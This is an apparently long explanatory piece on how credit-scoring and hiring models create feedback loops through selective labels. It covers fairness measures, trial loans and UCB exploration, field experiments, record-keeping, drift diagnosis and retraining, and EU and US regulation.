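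If a lender earns $100 on repayment and loses $400 on default, a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying makes nothing on average. But if repaying raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 88%, the next loan earns $40 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses to lend again. The first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × $40, or $32, in the next round. An applicant just below break-even is also worth accepting, since the first loan loses very little on average.

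The effect of a fairness rule depends on how the lender measures unfairness. One measure, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A lender can lower this rate only by accepting more people from that group, so giving the measure more weight never reduces anyone's chance of acceptance. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, which a lender can also shrink by rejecting more people from the better-off group.

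The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit score data. With the Rawlsian measure, for every policy that gave fairness too little weight, some fairer policy would have been at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The table shows how large the weight had to be to avoid this when a default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points.

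| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight on fairness that was not a mistake | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

When the lender gave fairness no weight, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases. With the egalitarian measure and a 75-point gain, the lender's later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness, because otherwise it lost more by rejecting creditworthy white applicants than it gained from lending to more Black applicants.

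The comparison counts only the second round of lending, not the lender's losses on the first. Leaving out those losses hardly matters for applicants just below the break-even point, but it could matter a good deal when the lender lowers its threshold by 75 or 100 points. If borrowers who repay then take their improved scores to a competitor, the competitor gets the $32 instead of the original lender.

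Defaults can improve a lender's results if it judges its policy by accuracy. The researchers simulated an extreme case in which scores fell by 150 points after a default and never rose. Putting some weight on fairness improved the lender's later accuracy, while Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender will be right only half the time about applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, but if a default lowers that chance to 20%, it will be right 80% of the time by rejecting them. This false improvement disappeared when the researchers instead measured the lender's results by its earnings and losses on accepted loans.

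### Should lenders aim for long-run fairness directly?

Instead of applying a fairness rule, a lender could choose the threshold that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit, as Liu and colleagues propose. In the five-band example, a lender willing to give up $5,000 would accept the top 40% of group A and raise its average score by 12 points. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) sets a different goal, that the average gain in qualification over time be equal across groups. Equal gains would preserve any initial gap, so a lender that wanted to close it would need a further goal.

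Both approaches require a good forecast of how loans will affect borrowers, and the evidence on real loans suggests that few lenders have one. A lender that wanted to reject a group could also forecast that borrowing would harm its members, and the rejections would prevent anyone from testing the forecast. Demographic parity is cruder, but a regulator can check it every month from application records.

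A strict short-run rule is hardest to justify when the protected group is small, its repayment rates are much lower and the lender has estimated them correctly. The rule is easiest to justify when the lender has underestimated those rates or when rejection does lasting damage. If a rejection lowered an applicant's credit score by 50 points, as Valdrighi and colleagues assume in their main simulations, anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying would be better off, on average, with a loan than with a rejection. Liu and colleagues think a real refusal has only a small effect on a credit score compared with a default. But refused applicants also lose things that scores don't measure, such as the chance to build a credit history or, in Coate and Loury's model, the incentive to train.

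Liu and colleagues also describe softer rules that penalise a gap between groups without forbidding it. These rules produce policies between full equality and no rule at all. In the five-band example, lending modestly more to group A helps its members, but lending too far down the list harms them.

### Fair among borrowers, unfair among applicants

To follow equal opportunity, a lender has to know which applicants would repay, but it sees outcomes only for those it accepted. In their paper on long-term fairness with selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality among all applicants.

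Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay if accepted. The lender accepts 30 people, and 27 of them repay. In group B, 80 would repay if accepted. The lender accepts 60 people, and 54 of them repay.

| | Group A, accepted only | Group B, accepted only | Group A, all applicants | Group B, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay or would repay | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
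| Share of decisions that are correct | 90% | 90% | 64% | 68% |
| Share of good risks accepted | 100% | 100% | 45% | 67.5% |

In the lender's own records, the groups do not differ on any of the three measures. Equal opportunity concerns the last row, which is always 100% among accepted people because the lender accepted all of them. If a developer trained a model to satisfy equal opportunity on repayment records alone, every possible model would satisfy it. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it needs only the acceptance rates, here 30% and 60%.

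The lender could fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this can hide unfairness if the model underestimates how many rejected applicants from group A would have repaid. Of the 70 people rejected from group A, 33 would have repaid. If the model predicts only 21, the lender will conclude that it accepted 27 of the group's 48 good risks, or 56%. If the predictions for group B are correct, the measured gap in equal opportunity is 11 percentage points, half the true gap of 22.5. A somewhat larger underestimate for group A would make the measured gap even smaller.

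For the share of people who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the measured gap between groups 1 and 0 equals

true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the model's average error on its rejected members. In the example, group A's rejection rate is 0.7 and the model underestimates its rejected applicants' repayment rate by 17 percentage points, so the lender underestimates the whole group's repayment rate by 12 points. To be sure that the true gap is no more than 4 points, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the error term within 2 points. The condition for equal opportunity is stricter.

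The lender can't observe ε directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by reweighting data on the people whom current or earlier models accepted. In partly simulated environments, an algorithm built on this estimate came close to the fairness and performance of one with access to every outcome. But reweighting only works if some accepted applicants resemble the rejected ones.

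## Should some applicants be accepted in order to learn about them?

Reweighting can't help with applicants who resemble nobody the lender has accepted, and most other corrections replace their missing outcomes with assumptions. A lender can instead accept some applicants whom its model would reject and see whether they repay. Researchers call this exploration. It produces real outcomes, but it costs money, and some of these applicants will default.

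### Why a fixed threshold can't find its own mistakes

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, study how selective labels affect a lender that wants to maximise the average of

d(y − c)

where d is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default, and c is the break-even repayment rate. With c = 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default costs 0.7. In thousands of dollars, those are the $300 and $700 of the running example.

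A lender may be rejecting a group that would repay often enough to be profitable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in this case, at least one of the models that perform best on the accepted applicants still rejects the group. The lender can't tell from its records whether it has that model or a better one, because the two differ only in how they treat people with no recorded outcomes.

Retraining may not correct a model that rejects too many applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues call a retraining method non-exploring if the new model never accepts anyone the old one would have rejected. A lender that starts with too strict a threshold and retrains this way never reaches the best one. Even if each retraining had a 1% chance of accepting someone the old model would have rejected, the lender would have at least a 90% chance of still using the wrong threshold after ten rounds. Some common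 algorithms are non-exploring whenever the current model makes no mistakes on its training data, because they change the model only in response to mistakes.

Other models can correct a threshold that is too high by extrapolating. If borrowers just above the threshold repay more often than expected, the next model may predict good repayment just below it too. But extrapolation can fail badly. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that collected repayment data above an initial FICO threshold, fitted a model to 10,000 sampled scores and then used the model to set its policy. Lenient starting thresholds could lead to nearly the best possible policy, but starting at 650 or above produced a model that was essentially useless for deciding whom to accept. More data of the same kind would not have fixed it.

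Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. A lender could accept everyone its model approves and one in 20 of the rest as a trial, then count each trial borrower 20 times when it retrains the model. They prove that a lender with enough data of this kind can get as close as it likes to the best policy. With few trial loans, the weighting makes the estimates erratic because a single default counts as 20.

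Exploration can also be slow. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that exploring policies in the earlier paper took 50 rounds to overtake the fixed threshold. A lender that waits two years for outcomes needs to learn in far fewer rounds, so it matters a great deal which applicants it tries.

### Choosing whom to try

The simplest method is to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. Their repayment rate estimates the rate for everyone the lender rejected, so the lender doesn't have to assume anything about how they compare with accepted applicants. This method is also the most expensive if the model is mostly right. At Monedo, the online lender that approved some loans at random, roughly three-quarters or more of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

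Lending just below the threshold costs less than lending far below it. In the running example, a loan to someone with a 68% chance of repaying loses $20 on average, while a loan to someone with a 40% chance loses $300. But a narrow band can miss the people the lender is wrong about. The lender estimated that short-file applicants had a 60% chance of repaying, so trial loans to people with estimates between 65% and 70% would not have reached any of them. Similarly, a few loans just under LendingClub's minimum score would not have revealed much about most of the applications below it in Mansouri's data.

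An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule judges each applicant by the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow. Lee and colleagues give a simple version for lending:

accept if p̂ + Δ > threshold

Here p̂ is the predicted chance of repayment and Δ is the margin of error. If the 60% estimate for short files came from ten borrowers, the margin is about 30 percentage points, so the upper bound is 90% and the lender accepts them. If 60 out of 100 had repaid, the margin would be just under 10 points and the upper bound just under 70%, so the lender would reject them. The lender no longer stops lending to a group because of a small, unlucky sample, though it still stops when a large sample shows poor repayment.

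The rule is not a lottery, because two people who apply on the same day with the same file get the same answer. However, it doesn't limit spending. The lender would have accepted all 500 short-file applicants at once. If their true repayment rate had been 60%, it would have lost $50,000 on that round, and it might have made another round of similar loans before enough defaults appeared to stop it. Lenders that wait a long time to see defaults would probably need to add a cap on trial loans.

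Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing trial borrowers, using simulated loan applications over ten quarters. One method chose at random from a band of uncertain cases, another favoured those with higher predicted repayment, and another chose at random among people whose margin of error overlapped the threshold. The results were very similar for all these methods and for a lender that took no trial borrowers. One likely reason is that every simulated lender began with a full quarter in which it knew everyone's outcome, so it had less to learn than a real lender would.

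The method that did best in that simulation made no trial loans. It added the predicted profit on rejected applicants to the model's training objective. This rewards the model for predicting high repayment among those applicants whether or not the evidence supports it, so the method's success on simulated data is a weak argument for doing without real repayment data.

### Trial loans to short-file applicants

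Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which has 1,000 applicants per round, 500 of them with short files, now lends to 25 randomly chosen short-file applicants each round. After four rounds it has made 100 such loans. The table compares the results it would typically see at the true repayment rate of 80% with those it would see if its original estimate of 60% were right.

| | True rate 80% | True rate 60% |
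|---|---|---|
| Trial loans repaid | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 95% range for the repayment rate | 72–88% | 50–70% |
| Profit or loss on the trial | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Decision afterwards | accept short files | keep rejecting them |
| Extra profit in each later round | $50,000 | none |

In the first case, the whole range lies above the 70% break-even rate, so the lender has good reason to accept everyone. In the second, it has spent $10,000, the profit on about 33 repaid loans, to confirm that it was right. Spread over four rounds, that cost is 2.5% of what it earns on long files.

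The trial is worth running even if the lender thinks its current view is very probably right. If the lender counts only one later round of full lending, a successful trial gains $60,000 and a failed one loses $10,000, so the trial makes money on average if the chance of an 80% rate is above one in seven. With several later rounds, an even smaller chance would be enough.

Even if the true repayment rate is 80%, there is about a one in three chance that the 95% range will extend below 70%. A lender that required the whole range to be above 70% would therefore often keep rejecting good borrowers. Checking only whether more than 70 of the 100 had repaid would give the right answer about 99% of the time.

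If the lender makes 100 loans in yearly rounds of 25 and outcomes take two years, it waits five years for the full result, compared with two years if it makes all the loans in the first round. Spreading them out saves money only if the lender can stop the trial early based on the first results, and it would have made 50 loans before the first 25 matured.

*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested the same idea and found that a lender could diagnose how serious its feedback loop was, at almost no cost, by approving just 2–5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject. The trial of 25 in 500 approved 5%. At 2%, the lender would make only ten trial loans per round, and after four rounds its range would run from 68% to 92%, which includes the break-even rate. A bank that rejects 50,000 people would make 1,000 trial loans at the same 2%. The number of trial loans in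 each group of interest therefore matters more than the percentage, and a sample large enough to diagnose a problem may be too small to show which applicants the model is wrong about.

They also found that accuracy was highest with no exploration, but that exploration improved rejection quality, meaning the ability to screen out defaulters. The earlier model that accepted 720 of 800 repayers and 100 of 200 defaulters may explain why. It was right about 88% of the people it accepted but only 56% of those it rejected, so each trial loan adds a case that the model is less likely to have judged correctly. A lender that tracked only accuracy would see it fall with exploration and might stop exploring.

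### Giving rejected applicants a second look

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes such a trial, which a South African lender ran in 2004. The lender's senior managers believed that branch staff were too strict, and they agreed to the experiment. The lender made four-month loans at an annualised rate of 200%. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

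About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches over two months. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them, judged 705 clearly unsuitable for reasons such as suspected fraud or very bad credit history, and classed the other 787 as marginal. Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants and displayed a message telling the officer to approve the loan. The chance of selection was 50% for marginal applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores.

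The officers were supposed to follow the message, but their pay gave them reason to avoid risk, and they made the loan in only 53% of cases. The repayment records therefore describe the selected applicants whom officers trusted most, rather than marginal applicants in general. When staff can veto trial cases, outcomes are again recorded only for the applicants they chose to accept, which is the selective labels problem the trial was meant to remove.

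Even so, the comparison between the 325 and the other 462 is fair, because only chance determined who was in which group. Six to twelve months later, people in the selected group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress and depression. The average effect across all the survey outcomes was positive. After 15 to 27 months, they were more likely to have a credit score, but the loans had not affected the scores themselves. Only about half of the selected group got a loan, so the effects on actual borrowers were probably about twice as large as the differences between the groups.

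The marginal loans seem to have made money, though much less than the lender's ordinary loans, and the estimated profit depends on assumptions about costs. That supports the managers' belief that staff were too strict. It is not known whether the managers would have relaxed the rules, because a bank holding company took over the lender before it could act on the results.

Borrowers in other places may not benefit. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) used a credit-scoring system to randomly assign loans to small-business owners in Manila who were on the margin of approval. The results did not support the usual argument that access to credit raises profits, business scale and household consumption.

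### Interviewing candidates to learn about them

An employer can learn about applicants more cheaply than a lender can, because it can interview them without hiring them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this approach on the records of a large US company that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. The records covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and one in ten interviews led to a hire.

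Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both first learned from the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a candidate would be hired if interviewed. The algorithms then chose among the 39,947 later applicants, picking as many people as the recruiters had and retraining after every 100 applications.

The ordinary algorithm, which uses supervised learning, ranked candidates by their predicted chance of being hired. The other used a UCB rule:

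score(X) = Ê[Y | X] + αB(X)

B(X) = √((X − X̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

V = Σ (Xⱼ − X̄)(Xⱼ − X̄)ᵀ, summed over the candidates j in the training data

Ê[Y | X] is the same kind of prediction the ordinary algorithm makes. B(X) is an exploration bonus. It is larger for candidates whose features X are further from the average X̄, especially on features that vary little in the training data. The researchers set the bonus's weight α to 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% range.

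Suppose the only feature is whether a candidate studied theatre. If four of 2,600 past interviewees did, the bonus B is about 0.50 for the next theatre graduate and almost zero for everyone else. Once 100 theatre graduates have been interviewed, B for the next one is down to about 0.10, and the algorithm ranks theatre graduates mainly by how earlier ones did.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
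|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |
| UCB without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below UCB |
| Supervised learning with racial quotas | 19% | about 10% |

Both algorithms chose candidates who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. By these estimates, the company would need about ten interviews per hire with its recruiters, 3.7 with UCB and 3.1 with supervised learning. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of the applicants. Compared with the recruiters, supervised learning chose fewer than half as many of them for interviews, and UCB chose more than twice as many. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did.

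The quota version performed badly largely because of timing. It had to match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, so it chose about one Black or Hispanic candidate per batch, however strong the candidates in that batch were. UCB could choose several in one batch and none in the next.

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because many of the people they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues addressed this in several ways. First, they looked only at people who had been interviewed, and compared those ranked in the top half by an algorithm with those ranked there by a model of the recruiters' choices. Where UCB and the recruiter model disagreed, 17% of UCB's choices were hired, compared with 6% of the recruiter model's.

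That comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters turned down. To include them, the researchers reweighted the interviewed candidates, as in reject inference:

estimated hiring rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / p(Xᵢ)

The sum covers the interviewed candidates whom the algorithm would also have chosen. N is the number of candidates the algorithm chooses, Yᵢ is 1 for a candidate who was hired, and p(Xᵢ) is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with features Xᵢ. This calculation produced the 27% and 32% in the table.

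The method needs outcomes to be missing at random, which is plausible here because the recruiters saw only what applicants entered in an online form and never met them. Li and colleagues could also test this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters were spotting hidden strengths, the few people whom strict recruiters let through should have done better at interview, but they did not.

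The same variation between recruiters was used to identify borderline candidates, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these candidates, 8.5% of those with high UCB scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. This difference favors UCB but is smaller than its margin of error, so most of the evidence that UCB improves the hiring rate comes from the other two comparisons.

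### Did the algorithm learn anything?

The company never used either algorithm, which limits what the study can show about exploration. If UCB selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn from only those five. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months they studied. The greater diversity came from the bonus itself, and whether it would last depends on how the additional candidates would have done.

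In a simulation, the researchers gradually raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until every one of them would be hired if interviewed. UCB detected the change much sooner than supervised learning because it was already interviewing more Black applicants. Both came to choose almost only Black candidates, but supervised learning took longer. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's quality, UCB sharply reduced the number it interviewed from that group, which a quota would not do.

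Using hiring as the measure of success also has a weakness, because candidates are hired only if the company's own managers like them and they accept the offer. If interviewers undervalue a group, interviewing more of its members will produce more rejections, and UCB will learn to stop choosing them. The company had performance ratings for too few employees to settle the matter. Among the 180 hires with both a rating and a score, those whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating, so there is no sign in this small group that recruiters were passing over candidates who were more likely to be hired to find better workers.

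### Harm, unequal treatment and cost

Exploration means lending to people whom the model expects to default, and some of them will. In the trial with a 60% repayment rate, 40 out of 100 people end up with a default on their record. A lender can reduce the damage by making the trial loans small, but small loans are less informative because a borrower who repays $100 may not repay $1,000. Forgiving the debt would also make the results less informative, because borrowers who knew it would be forgiven would have less reason to repay. The South African results suggest that borrowers can gain on average even at very high interest, but the British payday-style loans lowered credit scores even without defaults. A lender therefore has a stronger case for exploring with cheap loans than with expensive ones.

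Not exploring also causes harm, which is easier to overlook. In the running example, the lender refuses 400 people per round who would have repaid. Four rounds of trial loans at the true repayment rate of 80% produce 20 defaults, after which those 400 people can borrow in every later round.

Another objection is that a lottery can treat similar applicants differently. Lee and colleagues warn that this might breach European non-discrimination law, and that customers may see randomness as unfair even where it is legal. Refusing a loan at random to someone the model expects to repay is hard to defend. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest a policy that accepts all such people and uses chance only for the rest, so that nobody does worse than under the ordinary threshold. They also note that a fixed pattern, such as accepting every nth applicant, could replace the lottery, though an applicant who missed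 out by one place might not find that fairer.

That defence works less well for jobs. A lender with enough money can make 25 more loans without refusing anyone else, but a company with a fixed number of interviews has to drop one candidate to try another. The dropped candidate has a complaint, particularly if race contributed to the other's exploration bonus. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm weakens the complaint, and in Li and colleagues' data the blinded version still interviewed more Black and Hispanic candidates than recruiters did. However, the Asian share also rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%.

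Applicants might also object to being part of an experiment without knowing it. The South African lender told nobody that chance had played a role. Telling people could change how they behave, but a lender could disclose that it approves some applications to test its model, without identifying them.

The FDIC manual gives cost as the reason lenders don't explore, and for a single lender it can be a good reason. Trial loans lose money if the model was right to reject the applicants. If it was wrong, competitors can see the new borrowers' repayment records at the credit bureau and offer them cheaper loans. Li and colleagues raise a similar point about hiring, where an employer gains less from finding overlooked candidates if its rivals are looking for them too. Some lenders may therefore explore too little, even when applicants as a whole would gain from more exploration.

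## How should a lender or employer run its retraining?

A trial loan is useful for retraining only if the lender can still identify it two years later and knows how likely that applicant was to get it. So the lender has to decide what to record long before it fits a new model.

### What to record about every applicant

A lender should keep the same record for everyone who applies. For the people it rejects, only the outcome will be missing.

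| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Features as they stood on the day of the decision | A default lowers a borrower's credit score, so a model trained on updated files learns to predict defaults from their consequences |
| Score, model version and threshold | The lender can't tell a change in its applicants from a change in its own rule |
| Staff overrides, with reasons | Accepted and rejected people with identical files may differ in ways nobody can trace |
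| Probability of acceptance | Trial loans get the wrong weight |
| Loan size and interest rate | Risky borrowers look the same as borrowers with expensive loans |
| Earlier applications and any advice given | People who followed advice look the same as people who already qualified |
| Outcome, and the date it became known | Young loans count as good ones |

Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a lender can still treat its outcomes as missing at random after using several scorecards, provided it has documented every change and knows exactly how it approved loans. It can't rely on that assumption once it has lost track of its old thresholds, even if no one ever overrode a score.

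When a lender changes the size of its trial, it should use each loan's probability of acceptance to weight the results. Suppose it lends to 50 of 1,000 applicants it would otherwise have rejected in one year, and 30 repay. The next year it lends to 100 of another 1,000, and 80 repay. Pooling the 150 loans gives a repayment rate of 73%. Counting each loan as 20 applicants in the first year and ten in the second gives 70%, the better estimate for all 2,000.

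The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires US lenders to keep consumers' applications, including rejected ones, and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months after telling applicants the decision. If a lender waits 24 months to see whether accepted applicants repay, it has about one month to use those results with the rejected applications before the rule allows it to delete the applications. A lender that plans to retrain should keep the rejected applications longer, perhaps without names and addresses to protect people's privacy.

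### Waiting for outcomes

If a lender wants a 24-month outcome for every loan, a model it trains in January 2027 can use only loans made by January 2025. If the lender spends six months building and checking the model and then uses it for two years, the last decisions will be based on loans made at least four and a half years earlier.

Shortcuts for handling loans that are still open can badly distort the estimated default rate. Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans a year ago, and 100 of them will default within 24 months. So far 40 have defaulted, 60 have been repaid early and 900 are still open. Counting the open loans as good gives a default rate of 4% and leaving them out gives 40%, while the true 24-month rate is 10%.

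Comparing loans at the same age is safer. If 4% of each year's loans usually default within 12 months and 6% of the latest ones have, the lender has an early warning. But it shouldn't assume that the 24-month rate will also rise by half, since a recession may have brought some defaults forward.

Retraining more often doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. A lender that retrains every year on two-year outcomes learns from people it accepted using an earlier model. In the example of the lender whose interest rates caused some of its defaults, the error halved with each retraining. With a two-year delay, the error would halve only every two years, however often the lender retrained.

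An employer may wait a year to give a new hire a first performance rating, and people who leave before then never get one. If the employer trains its model only on rated employees, it filters the data a third time, after choosing whom to interview and whom to offer a job. It should at least record who left, when and why.

A company that sells hiring tools may never see job performance ratings, because they are in the employer's personnel system. Unless the employer shares them, the vendor knows at most whom its tool recommended and whom the employer interviewed or hired. A model retrained on those records learns to predict recruiters' choices.

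The employer can't safely rely on the vendor's own accuracy figures either. Liu and colleagues point out that vendors usually develop a model on a different population from the one it will serve. They cite an outside test in which a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed 67% of patients with the condition, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. An employer could require the vendor by contract to share every applicant's score, including the scores of those the tool didn't recommend. The employer could then compare the scores with its own performance ratings.

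US bank supervisors similarly consider it sound practice to check a vendor's model against real outcomes, even if the vendor won't share its code or data. This recommendation appears in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators.

### A test set that looks like the applicants

The lender should test a new model on the most recent applicants whose loans have run long enough to show whether they repay, and keep those people out of the training data. If it has made trial loans, the test set can combine ordinary and trial borrowers, each weighted by the number of applicants they represent. Without trial loans, it needs an evaluation that corrects for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, such as the Bayesian method that Kozodoi and colleagues tested at Monedo.

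The doubly robust estimator, a standard alternative in statistics, combines weights with predictions of the missing results and is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that it suits lending poorly because the lender has no results for rejected applicants from which to learn the predictions. They add that the method scores one loan at a time, so it can't estimate a ranking measure such as AUC.

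Some applicants may have had no chance of acceptance even in the trial. If they make up 15% of the pool, the lender should report the model's accuracy for the other 85% and say that its accuracy for the rest is unknown.

### Finding out what has changed

Suppose a lender's bad rate rises from 10% one year to 14% the next. It has 1,000 applicants each year, and a fixed model sorts them into high, middle and low scores. The table gives three possible explanations.

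| | Last year | Lender's rule changed | Applicant pool changed | Repayment changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high scores | 600 | 600 | 360 | 600 |
| Applicants with middle scores | 300 | 300 | 540 | 300 |
| Applicants with low scores | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Who gets a loan | high, middle | everyone | high, middle | high, middle |
| Bad rate, high scores | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Bad rate, middle scores | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
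| Bad rate, low scores | unknown | 50% | unknown | unknown |
| **Bad rate of all loans** | **10%** | **14%** | **14%** | **14%** |

The lender can tell these apart with three comparisons. The first two don't use repayment outcomes, so the lender can make them long before the loans mature.

1. **Did the rule change?** Apply last year's model and threshold to this year's applicants and compare the results with the actual decisions. Any difference comes from a new model, a new threshold or staff overrides.
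2. **Did the applicant pool change?** Score all applicants from both years with the same model, including those rejected, and count how many fall in each band. Comparing only borrowers could mistake a change in the rule for a change in the pool.
3. **Did repayment change?** Compare bad rates within each band for loans of the same age, using only bands in which the lender accepted people in both years. Overridden cases need a separate count, because a change in whom staff turn away can make a band look safer although nobody's behaviour has changed.

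If more than one of these has changed at once, the lender can apply last year's bad rate in each band to this year's mix of borrowers. Any difference between the result and this year's actual bad rate comes from changes within the bands. If the lender accepts nobody with a low score, none of the comparisons can show whether repayment in that group has changed.

If repayment has changed, the lender still needs to know why:

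- In a recession, loans made in earlier years start to default more often at the same time, and so do other lenders' loans.
- If applicants are gaming a feature, those who have had it for years still repay as before, while those who acquired it recently repay less often than the model predicts.
- If the better risks have gone elsewhere, the lender should see fewer applications in that band. Credit bureau records may show former applicants repaying loans from its competitors.
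- If the lender's own interest rates are causing defaults, borrowers just above the cut-off for a higher rate will default noticeably more than those just below it.

To find out whether its model is changing who applies, a lender could introduce a new version in some regions a year before the others. A recession would probably affect both sets of regions, so if applications from people with short credit histories fell only where the new model was in use, that would point to the model. But people talk to friends in other regions, so some of the drop would spread there and the effect would look smaller than it is.

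### When to retrain

A trigger for retraining should allow for chance. With 300 middle-score loans and an expected default rate of 20%, the number of defaults would usually fall between about 46 and 74, so the 84 in the last column of the table are good evidence of a real change. A lender with only 30 such loans would expect six defaults and could easily see eight or nine by chance.

The Federal Reserve's guidance lets each bank choose its own trigger. It suggests considering an adjustment, a recalibration or a new model when performance deviates meaningfully from expectations, but gives no figure or timetable. In the example, the bad rate rose by two-fifths in both bands, so the model still ranks people correctly. The lender could multiply the predicted default rates by 1.4 and avoid the risks of refitting the whole model. If the lender breaks even at a 30% bad rate, it would still lend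 to people with middle scores.

| What the lender finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Its own rule changed | Decide whether the new rule is profitable; the model may be fine |
| The pool changed, but repayment within bands did not | Keep the model, revise forecasts of losses and find out who left |
| Repayment changed for outside reasons | Recalibrate or retrain on recent loans, keeping older ones |
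| Applicants are gaming a feature | Retrain with less reliance on that feature, and expect people to adapt again |
| The lender's own terms cause defaults | Change the terms; retraining would only predict the defaults better |
| A group has no outcomes | Make trial loans; retraining has nothing to learn from |

Retraining is most likely to do harm just after the lender raises its approval threshold. The newest loans then include nobody who scored just below the new threshold, so a model trained only on those loans lacks the lender's earlier data on similar applicants.

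### Checks by group before release

Before releasing a new model, the lender should run it alongside the current one on all recent applicants and compare the results for each group. Suppose the current model accepts all 500 short-file applicants from the running example, but the new one rejects them all because it learned from a recent sample in which only six of ten short-file borrowers repaid.

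| Check for short-file applicants | Result |
|---|---|
| Share accepted by the current model | 100% |
| Share accepted by the new model | 0% |
| People who would lose access to a loan | 500 |
| Repayment outcomes behind the change | 10 |

The last row is the reason not to approve the new model yet. Ten outcomes are too few to justify shutting out a group, so the lender should keep making at least some of these loans until it has more outcomes. A manager who looked only at the forecast for the whole portfolio would see the bad rate falling and might well approve the model.

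The lender should also compare predicted with actual repayment among the group's accepted members, and check how many models in a row have rejected the group. An analyst can fit a simple decision tree to the new model's rejections to find rejected combinations that nobody thought to check. Employers should do these checks separately for each job, because pooling jobs can hide a disparity, as the pymetrics records showed.

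US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications. They can estimate it from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates tend to make gaps between groups look smaller.

### European law on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is unusual in that it explicitly mentions feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that occur.

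That duty doesn't yet apply to credit or hiring. In 2026 the European Union postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category of systems that includes employment and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Credit scoring falls under essential services. A private company's system already on the market by December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. Lenders and regulators may disagree about how much retraining counts as a significant change, and some lenders may keep an outdated model to avoid the question.

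It is also unclear how far Article 15 covers the problem of selective labels. The wording most obviously fits a model that updates itself while in use, whereas many lenders build a replacement every few years. The clause concerns biased outputs that influence later inputs, but when a lender rejects a group, the harm comes from data it never collects. A regulator could reasonably read the clause to include both cases, though a lender could dispute that reading.

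The 2026 amendments also let companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They give systems whose outputs influence later inputs as a particular reason for allowing this. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender may therefore have to collect the data again to check each new model. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin.

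### US rules for lenders

The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes and watching for changes in clients, data and markets, but it never mentions rejected applicants. A bank could therefore follow it closely, test its model on accepted borrowers every quarter and still miss the errors that matter most here, which are in the model's predictions for people the bank rejected. The guidance does list data constraints as a source of risk, so a bank's own reviewers have grounds to raise the issue.

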